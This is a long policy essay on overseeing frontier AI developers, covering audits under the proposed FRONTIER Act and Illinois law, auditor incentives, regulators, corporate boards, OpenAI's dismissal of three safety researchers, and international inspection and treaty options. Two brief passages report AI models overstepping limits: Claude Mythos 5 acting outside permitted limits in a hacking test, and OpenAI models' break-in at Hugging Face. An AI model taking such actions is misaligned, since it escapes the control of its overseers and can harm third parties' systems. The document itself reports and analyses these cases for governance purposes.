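In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The ban targets the process that could make AI progress too fast for any government to follow. But developers already use models to write training code and run experiments, so the law would have to limit how much of that work AI may do. METR has found that models' research abilities are getting harder to measure, so inspectors would struggle to tell when a company had exceeded the limit.

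## Independent audits and licensed auditors

Independent auditors, as well as government inspectors, can check AI developers. An independent auditor is usually a private organisation that the developer pays, and it can examine the company's records, staff and models and report what it finds.

Auditors can assess whether a developer followed its own safety framework (compliance) or whether that framework is good enough (adequacy). A company that promises to try 20 hacking challenges on every model before release, and always does, would pass a compliance audit but could still fail an adequacy assessment if the challenges were too easy to reveal a dangerous ability. Compliance is much easier to judge because the company has already written the standard, but relying on compliance audits alone favours companies that promise little.

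### Two tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a US House bill that would also create emergency suspension orders, would apply the harder question only to the biggest companies. It measures size over the previous 36 months.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| AI spending | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
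| Compliance audit | Every year | Every year |
| Adequacy assessment | None | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who does it | Any competent, independent third party | A licensed independent verification organisation does the adequacy assessment |

A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a start-up that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would need neither kind of audit. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, supports the bill but wants either test to be enough for the top tier. Congress should make the same change to the lower tier, since a company can build a dangerous model before it has any customers. Congress may still have time to amend the bill, as none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this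 Summer*).

An adequacy assessment would work as follows.

1. The licensed auditor examines the company's records, staff and systems, including its internal use of models. It sends its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company cannot get it toned down first.
2. The company has 14 days to tell the auditor what it will do about any recommended corrections.
3. The auditor has seven days to give an opinion on whether that would be enough.
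4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends Commerce the main findings and the auditor's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
5. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the auditor has seven days to report it. If the auditor decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the case for a possible emergency order.

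The bill does not explicitly require a developer to follow the auditor's recommendations. A developer could publish the criticism, reply that it will change nothing, and keep selling the model. Commerce might close this gap when it writes the detailed rules, and bad publicity would put some pressure on the developer, but the bill itself should require developers to correct serious faults by a deadline.

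### How an auditor gets and loses a licence

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the auditors. Applicants would have to submit a plan covering their tests and methods, how they will prescribe corrections and check that companies make them, and how they will keep up with changes in the technology. They would also have to name their subcontractors and describe their staff's qualifications.

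The under secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of safety. No existing method can ensure that, so an under secretary who took the words literally would license nobody. In practice, the under secretary would probably accept the best methods available, and it would be more honest to write that standard into the bill.

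The under secretary must revoke the licence of an auditor that submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or broke its other duties under the bill. An auditor also loses its licence if its methods become obsolete, or if models it verified turn out to fall short of the required level. In the last case, it can keep the licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

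Revoking licences when models fail gives auditors a reason to care about results as well as paperwork. But catastrophes are too rare to expose most bad auditors. Suppose a careless auditor has two clients, each with a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year. After five years, the auditor would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record (0.99¹⁰). Commerce therefore has to find failures before they cause harm. The bill lets it order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an auditor's findings, and it should do this routinely for a random sample of audits.

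The exception for auditors who gave a warning could also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, because even a warning buried in a long report might later save their licence. Requiring auditors to rank their recommendations, and to state which ones a company must carry out before release, would make this tactic less useful.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophes

Under the bill, a developer has done enough to reduce risk if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The bill gives no formula, but a natural reading is:

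expected benefit > chance of a catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe

Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year, and the catastrophe in question would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of catastrophe was below 2% a year. Even a 1% annual chance adds up to almost 10% over ten years, which few people would consider acceptable. Also, much of the benefit would go to the developer and its customers, while the victims might include people who never used the model.

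An auditor would also struggle to estimate the probability. One expert might put it at one in 10,000 and another at one in 20, which would make the expected annual loss either $100 million or $50 billion. The model would pass easily on the first estimate and fail badly on the second. METR's review of Anthropic offered only a "best guess" that the risk was low. The benefits would be hard to estimate too, and most of the figures would come from the developer.

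Another fault of the standard, which better estimates would not fix, is that it compares totals. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would reduce the same model's expected annual loss from $5 billion to $1 billion. The model passes without the safeguard because $20 billion is more than $5 billion, although leaving it out would be reckless. British workplace law handles this better by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

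An auditor could apply the bill's standard sensibly in two stages. The auditor would first calculate the break-even probability, which is the benefit divided by the loss, and ask whether the evidence can rule out a higher probability of that loss. The benefit should include only what the model adds to existing models. If the company's previous model already provides $18 billion of the $20 billion, the new one adds $2 billion, and the break-even probability falls from 2% to 0.2%. The auditor would then ask whether each safeguard the company left out would cost too much for the risk it removes. The under secretary could require both stages, because the bill lets Commerce set minimum requirements for assessments.

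### Illinois, OpenAI and Google

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but that negotiators removed it after months of industry pressure.

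The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly audits from 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor checks that the company follows its framework and that the framework covers ten required topics, such as the security of model weights. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the company's treatment of each topic is good enough. Auditors do not need a licence. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

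The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in this area. It is unclear whether an Illinois audit requirement enacted in 2026 but starting in 2028 would count as new. If it did, some companies would not have to be audited at all. For example, a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI in three years would need an audit under Illinois law but not under the federal bill.

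OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) also proposes yearly compliance audits. In addition, organisations certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that tests models, would periodically assess matters such as security and progress towards self-improving AI. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

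This design protects companies from a slow or overcautious regulator. But a company under commercial pressure could release a model despite bad evaluation results, as long as it published the findings and its response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's document, contrasts this with Anthropic's proposal, which would let the government block a release. It also notes that most of what the scheme needs, including the assessors, does not exist yet.

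Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. The industry would pay for it, a federal agency would supervise it, and its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. The proposal is partly modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers. Thomas (2026), who had suggested a FINRA for AI in April, notes that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a similar body in July.

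Google proposes starting with yearly compliance audits by established audit firms and adding adequacy audits once the FARO has agreed on technical standards. That order is reasonable, but the proposed limits on auditors are too tight. Auditors would see "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", companies could respond to the findings before the report was final, and only the FARO would receive the report.

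The collapse of the German payments company Wirecard in 2020 shows the danger of relying on a client's documents. About €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably never existed. The *Financial Times* reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for years failed to check directly with a Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. An auditor of an AI company who is limited to a standard file could make the same mistake, because the file might describe a monitoring system that hardly works.

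| | Question | Auditor | Who sees the results | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Compliance, and adequacy for very large developers | Licensed for adequacy | Government, and the public with redactions | Commerce, if the risk is imminent |
| Illinois | Compliance | Any competent, independent third party | Government and the public, with redactions | None |
| OpenAI | Compliance, plus technical assessments | Independent auditors and certified assessors | CAISI for technical assessments; the public for pre-release evaluations | None |
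| Google | Compliance first, adequacy later | Audit firms | The FARO | None specified |

### Regulatory markets

The FRONTIER Act's licensing system resembles an older idea called regulatory markets. King traces it to an April 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best way to achieve them. Companies must buy regulation from one of these firms.

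For example, a government might set a maximum acceptable rate of serious cyber incidents. One private regulator might require its clients to monitor every agent, while another might restrict what agents can access. If the second method worked as well at half the cost, clients would move to it, and the first regulator would have to improve. Officials would not need to know in advance which method was better, an advantage in a field that changes quickly.

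Licensing private auditors works best when the government can measure outcomes, as it can with common incidents. For rare catastrophes, the government has to judge the auditors' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise the auditors were supposed to supply. King therefore wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI as well. An earlier draft of the bill would have given the centre $100 million a year, but the FRONTIER Act does not.

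### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

King expects competition to reward good auditors, because no developer wants one known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers also have a reason to avoid auditors with a reputation for finding faults.

The best evidence on this comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

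For about half of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made the changes together, we don't know how much each one contributed. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. But if auditors will misreport measurements that someone else can check, they will probably be at least as willing to distort judgements that nobody can check.

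Competition can make this worse. "Customer-Driven Misconduct" (Bennett et al., 2013) studied 11,423 vehicle-emissions testing stations in New York State and found that stations with more competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates. These stations were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

An inadequate framework can win approval even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors has an independent 20% chance of mistakenly approving it. The chance that at least one would approve it is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and a developer that sounds out all five before hiring can hire one that would.

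The bill bars companies and their compliance auditors from having a financial interest in each other, bars payment for those audits from depending on the result, and requires licensed auditors to disclose where their money comes from. The threat of losing a licence also gives auditors a reason to resist pressure from clients. These protections are useful, but developers can still choose their auditors, which the Gujarat reform did not allow. Commerce could instead assign licensed auditors and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, so the industry would still bear the cost.

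If Congress prefers to let companies choose their auditors, it could at least borrow a rule from financial auditing. American listed companies have to announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. A similar rule for AI developers would make it harder to quietly drop a strict auditor. Commerce should also forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they assess. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

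### Too few qualified auditors

Financial auditors often do poor work, even though their profession is established and has agreed standards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, found that in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure for the four largest firms was 20%. These figures overstate how often accounts are wrong, because inspectors choose many of the audits for their apparent risk and a badly supported opinion can still be right. But AI auditors would start with far less experience and no settled methods.

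The bill's timetable depends on finding qualified auditors. Very large developers must hire a licensed auditor within a year of Commerce licensing the first one with room for a client. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. If the first licence followed in October, developers would have until October 2028 to hire an auditor, and the first report might not arrive until April 2029. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. But one auditor with room for a single client would start the one-year deadline for every very large developer, even if no other auditor were available.

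King hopes that former employees of AI companies will found audit firms. They have the right skills, but many own shares in their old employers, so the independence rules would have to require them to sell those shares or bar them from related audits. OpenAI proposes government grants for new assessment organisations and suggests that AI could do some of the work. Both would help, provided an auditor did not rely mainly on a model made by the company it was auditing.

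The bill lets auditors subcontract specialised work, so a small firm could hire biologists for one assessment and security experts for another. This is a good partial answer to the shortage. It would also make sense to start with compliance audits, which need fewer specialists, and to limit the first adequacy assessments to dangers that have the best tests, such as hacking.

### Protecting auditors from lawsuits

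The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by an auditor's wilful misconduct, and would need "clear and convincing" evidence. An auditor that carelessly overlooked an obvious danger would owe nothing. One that deliberately lied in a report could lose its licence, but would also owe nothing if the result was $5 billion in property damage and no injuries.

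The argument for shielding auditors from liability is that few firms would take the job otherwise. An auditor might earn a few million dollars from an audit, while a single catastrophe could lead to claims for billions, and insurers have no record of past claims to use in pricing coverage. The shield also covers only the auditor, so victims could still sue the developer.

Some protection is therefore reasonable, but this much removes a reason to be careful, especially since an auditor could go many years before losing its licence over a failure. A cap on liability would be better. Germany limits what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence to €16 million. Congress could set a similar limit for careless AI auditors, high enough to encourage care but low enough for them to insure against, and give no protection to those that lie.

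## Public, corporate and international oversight bodies

An auditor can report that a company takes too many risks, but only public authorities and the company's board can make it stop. How far any of these bodies can restrain a developer depends on what information it can access, what it can order the developer to do, who funds it and who can overrule it.

### Five public bodies

| Body | What it can see | What it can order | Who pays | Who can overrule it |
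|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's DIGIT office | Registrations, incident reports, quarterly risk summaries | Registration, fees and fines of $1,000 a day | Large developers | Governor, legislature, courts |
| New York attorney general's AI unit | What its investigations and whistleblowers uncover | Nothing directly, but it can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The state | Courts |
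| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing | Congress | Commerce secretary |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing | UK government | Ministers |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models, on demand | Through the Commission: corrections, restrictions, recalls and fines | EU budget | European Commission, EU courts |

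DIGIT, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, is part of New York's Department of Financial Services. Spangler reports that its first full-time employee is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, who used to run compliance at an AI security company. The office will collect the information that the RAISE Act requires and recommend changes to the law, but it cannot block a release.

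The attorney general's AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit will take developers to court. According to EconoTimes, the unit was still hiring in mid-November, six weeks before the act takes effect. New Yorkers elect their attorney general separately from their governor, so a governor could not order the attorney general to drop a case against a company. The drawback of having two offices is that the unit needs the reports DIGIT receives in order to sue, so they will have to share evidence quickly.

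The federal government is a bigger threat to both offices than any developer. President Trump's order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so either the task force has to persuade judges or Congress has to pass a law that overrides the states. A White House official told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation. The similarity between New York's and California's rules weakens that complaint, but it would be stronger if more states wrote their own versions.

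### Access without authority

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and told it to concentrate on standards and national security. No statute defines the centre's job, so he did not need Congress's approval, and a later secretary could change the job again or close the centre.

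A House discussion draft would make the centre more secure. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes how the draft would establish CAISI by statute and authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the 2024 figure. The centre could also charge fees to auditors and large developers, and pay technical experts more than the normal government scale allows. Higher pay is probably the most useful of these changes, because AI companies offer good researchers far more than a civil servant earns. But Congress would still have to approve the money each year, and the secretary would still appoint the director.

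The UK AI Security Institute, part of a government department, has no legal power to demand access to a model, but it is well resourced. The British government gave it an initial £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Developers let it run demanding tests, including the hacking challenge in which Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the permitted limits. That incident is a reason to supervise the testers as well. A public institute that runs dangerous experiments should have to report accidents, just as a developer does.

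ControlAI proposes turning national institutes like this one into regulators, with an AI Safety Board that could order a model or application to be shut down. The main objection is that companies may speak less freely to an institute that can punish them. The main argument in favor is that voluntary access is most likely to fail when a company has something to hide.

American aviation deals with this problem by separating investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules. A government could copy this by leaving its AI institute as a scientific tester and giving a separate regulator the power to require tests. The institute would keep most of its good relations with developers, and developers could no longer refuse to be tested.

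### What the EU AI Office can enforce

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the five bodies that can get a model without the developer's consent. The AI Act introduced its rules for general-purpose models in three stages.

- On 2 August 2025, the duties of companies that release new models began.
- On 2 August 2026, the Commission's powers to enforce those duties began.
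- By 2 August 2027, models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply too.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the part of the act that covers high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

An enforcement case would go roughly as follows.

1. The office asks the developer for documents. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a danger.
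2. If the documents are not enough, or the panel has raised an alert about a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model and its source code.
3. The Commission can tell the developer to meet its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer that refuses.
5. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

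These are strong powers for a small staff. If half of the unit's 36 people worked in three teams of six, and each team took two months to evaluate a model, they could evaluate 18 models a year. This assumes that none of them had to defend an earlier decision in court. The office can hire outside experts, but its own staff still have to judge whether the experts are right.

The office is also not independent of politics. The Commission decides whether to restrict an American model and also negotiates trade with the United States, so it could treat a developer leniently to protect a trade deal. A separate agency with a fixed budget and a director whom the Commission could not easily dismiss would be harder to influence. The office has legal authority only within the EU, though a developer that wants European customers has a good reason to fix a fault everywhere.

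### How boards and trusts are meant to work

A company's board can see more than any regulator and can order any action the company is able to take, including cancelling a release. But investors usually choose the directors and can replace them. Some AI developers have therefore changed whose interests the directors must serve, or who chooses them.

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose. Both are registered in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, not members of the public whom the company puts at risk. The shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

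Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. Under the design it published in 2023, the trustees gain the right to choose most of the directors. This gives some power to people who do not profit from a rushed release. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, so the trust works best when investors don't strongly object to it.

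At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained conditions, including that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release and that directors deciding safety questions must consider OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business that the foundation was meant to oversee.

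OpenAI's earlier board had already found that a legal power can be hard to use. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. They had the authority to dismiss him but had not persuaded the staff or the investors, without whom the company would have been worth very little.

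Boards also depend on executives for information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Banks address this problem with "three lines of defence", which the legal scholar Jonas Schuett has proposed adapting to AI. The teams that build a product manage its risks. A separate risk team sets limits and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors check both and report directly to the board, so an executive cannot remove bad news before the board sees it.

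For internal audit to work at an AI company, the auditors need to understand the models. The board also needs to control the auditors' pay and dismissal, because otherwise a chief executive who dislikes a report can replace the people who wrote it.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. It later named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

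The researchers gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

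OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that its work required a high degree of trust. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right, and parts of both could be true. An employee can break a real rule while doing legitimate safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To decide between the accounts, an investigator would need the written policy, the material the researchers shared, and records of how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule. OpenAI did not say publicly which information was involved, and because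 its investigation was internal, outsiders have only the company's account of what it found.

The researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement among other staff, and it could have that effect regardless of who is right. An employee who does not know which answer to an evaluator could get them fired will probably say less, and the evaluator may not notice what the employee left out.

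Whistleblower laws do little to protect staff who speak to outside evaluators. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to METR, which is a private organisation. The House discussion draft would protect employees and contractors who lawfully report violations of federal AI law, and entitle victims of retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay. It would not clearly protect a researcher who explains to an evaluator why a test is weak, because a weak test may not break any law.

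A developer has secrets it should protect, such as how it guards its model weights, so staff cannot have an unlimited right to share information. The contract with an evaluator could list what employees may discuss without asking, and name someone who must decide unclear cases within two working days. The board's safety committee should have to approve the dismissal of anyone who works with evaluators, after hearing from that person. Evaluators can also rely less on individual employees if they can read internal documents themselves, as METR's staff now can at Anthropic.

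### An inspection agency

National regulators and company boards have no authority over a developer in another country. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence might eventually need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries declare their material, and the agency's inspectors check these declarations by measuring the material, sealing containers, installing cameras and taking samples. A board of 35 countries governs the agency, and member states pay for it.

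An AI agency would track chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them and few companies can make the most advanced ones. It might work like this:

1. Countries declare their AI chips and data centres. Manufacturers report their sales, so that the agency can compare the two totals.
2. Inspectors visit data centres, check serial numbers and measure electricity use.
3. Developers keep records of each large training run, including saved versions of the partly trained model. Inspectors pick parts of the run at random, repeat them and check that they get the same result.
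4. If something does not match, the agency asks for an explanation, then reports the country to its governing board.

Random checks can work well on declared chips. If a country misuses 1% of them, inspecting 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), provided that an inspection always reveals misuse. Repeating part of a training run is also feasible, since repeating 1% of the larger example model's training would take 1,000 chips four weeks.

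Undeclared chips are a much harder problem. Training the smaller example model takes 10,000 chips for four weeks, or 1,000 chips for 40 weeks. With cooling, 10,000 H100s draw about 15 megawatts, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes, and satellites or grid records might reveal that demand. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, after three years about 370 chips could train an equally capable model in four weeks. That many chips would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

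The nuclear comparison has other weaknesses. A thief can copy a model's weights onto a hard drive in hours, which is impossible with enriched uranium. A data centre that trains a dangerous model also looks much like one that runs a video service, so inspectors would have to examine what the chips compute. Companies would object that this exposes trade secrets, and governments that it exposes military work. Inspectors could examine encrypted records or work inside a secure room, but countries would first have to trust the equipment.

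Good inspections don't guarantee enforcement. The IAEA's board can refer a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members, so an AI agency that relied on the council could publicly report cheating by either country but could not force it to stop.

### A joint laboratory

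Countries could do some AI research together. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which 12 countries founded in 1954. Its member states contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on the council. A similar body for AI could develop safety methods that any developer could use, or build frontier models itself.

A laboratory that only did safety research would need little verification. Each member would mainly want proof that the others had paid their share and were not withholding results, and visiting scientists could check both by working there. This is the easiest of the three international models to accept, but it would not restrain anyone outside the laboratory.

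Some proponents want a joint laboratory to be the only place in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. Members would then have to check that no one else was building it, which would require the same chip records and inspections that an inspection agency would need. They would also have to stop one another from taking the results for their own use. One safeguard would be to split the keys that decrypt a model's weights, so that several countries had to agree before anyone could move the weights.

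A country that leads in AI has an obvious reason to refuse to join a shared laboratory, since it would share its lead with its rivals. The laboratory could also make powerful AI arrive sooner, or give every member's spies a single target. CERN spends well over a billion dollars a year, far less than the hundreds of billions that investors put into AI. A laboratory that tried to compete with private developers would therefore need far more money than any scientific collaboration has had.

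ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, is a useful precedent for joint AI safety research because China, Russia and the United States are all members. It shows that rivals can build difficult technology together, but may do so slowly. The members signed their agreement in 2006 and first hoped to start the machine in 2016. They now expect research to begin in 2034. AI safety research on a similar timeline would study models no longer in use.

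Sharing on a smaller scale is more likely. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic amount of computing power (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Countries could use these pools to test models in their own languages. Models can be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles than in English, and a developer in California has little reason to look for such faults.

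### A treaty that limits development

A treaty could limit AI development directly, for example by capping training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a twelfth of what the smaller example model needs, and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips. At half utilisation, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the cap, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could not easily exceed the cap.

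Compliance would depend on chip records and inspections like those of an AI inspection agency, together with satellite images, intelligence and whistleblowers. The institute would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would let developers do more under the same cap. This restriction would be extremely hard to verify because a new training method, unlike chips that inspectors can count, may exist only in a few people's notes.

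International oversight has a mixed record in arms control. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 on-site inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces, and for years each side had a fairly good idea of what the other had. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a huge secret weapons programme. Missiles are large and easy to count, but AI research is closer to biology, because in both fields the same people and equipment can do harmless or dangerous work.

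How reliable verification must be depends on what a country could gain by cheating. Let G be the value of the lead that it would gain if it escaped detection, L its loss if the others caught it, and p the chance that they would. Cheating does not pay if:

p × L > (1 − p) × G

If the gain from cheating undetected equals the loss from being caught, the chance of detection must be above 50% to deter cheating. If the gain is ten times the loss, the chance must be above 91%. A government that believes superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage over its rivals will see a very large gain from cheating, so it will expect its rivals to cheat and may refuse to sign a treaty. A government that believes superintelligence would kill everyone gains nothing by cheating. The prospects for a treaty therefore depend less on inspection technology than on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing come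 to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown in AI development, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A company that slows down alone loses customers to one that doesn't. A treaty would remove that disadvantage only if it also covered the companies that oppose a slowdown.

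### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The list of signers grew over the following days. The Prime Minister of Canada's first version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), also names four civil society supporters, including LawZero. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later by the Dutch government, lists more governments.

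| List | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | From the US: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face. From elsewhere: Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs |
| Netherlands, 10 November | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | The same, without Sakana AI |

According to Macron, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call by 23 November (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc reported the day after the meeting that China, Google and Meta had not signed either (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

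The signers promise to work towards common ways of evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to share information about serious incidents. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have a way to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use.

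The promises have important qualifications. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and nothing prevents a developer from deciding for itself when that is the case. The duty to be able to shut down a model covers only operations the developer controls, which excludes copies of open-weight models on other people's computers. Signers acknowledge the danger that people will remove these models' safeguards but do not agree on a remedy.

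The Paris Call is a political declaration, not a treaty, so no court can enforce it and no agency checks compliance. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that it "lacks teeth". The signers' firmest promise is "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little in countries without such standards.

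OpenAI signed the declaration a month after it announced the three dismissals. In it, developers recognise the importance of reporting lines that "protect internal researchers". OpenAI could show how it interprets that phrase by publishing its rules for contact with evaluators.

Voluntary promises can still have an effect. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks. Many did, and California and New York later made frameworks compulsory for large developers. The Paris promises could develop in the same way, but they start with a narrower group of companies. Macron wants countries to let companies into their markets only if they accept the declaration's principles, but the countries would first have to turn those principles into rules precise enough to enforce.

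### The UN secretary-general's call

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the end of the special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, hosted by the UN and Barbados. The Express Tribune quotes him asking countries to develop, "within the next year", an inclusive multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with "independent and credible oversight". The framework would include common safety measures and testing approaches, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford to do this work.

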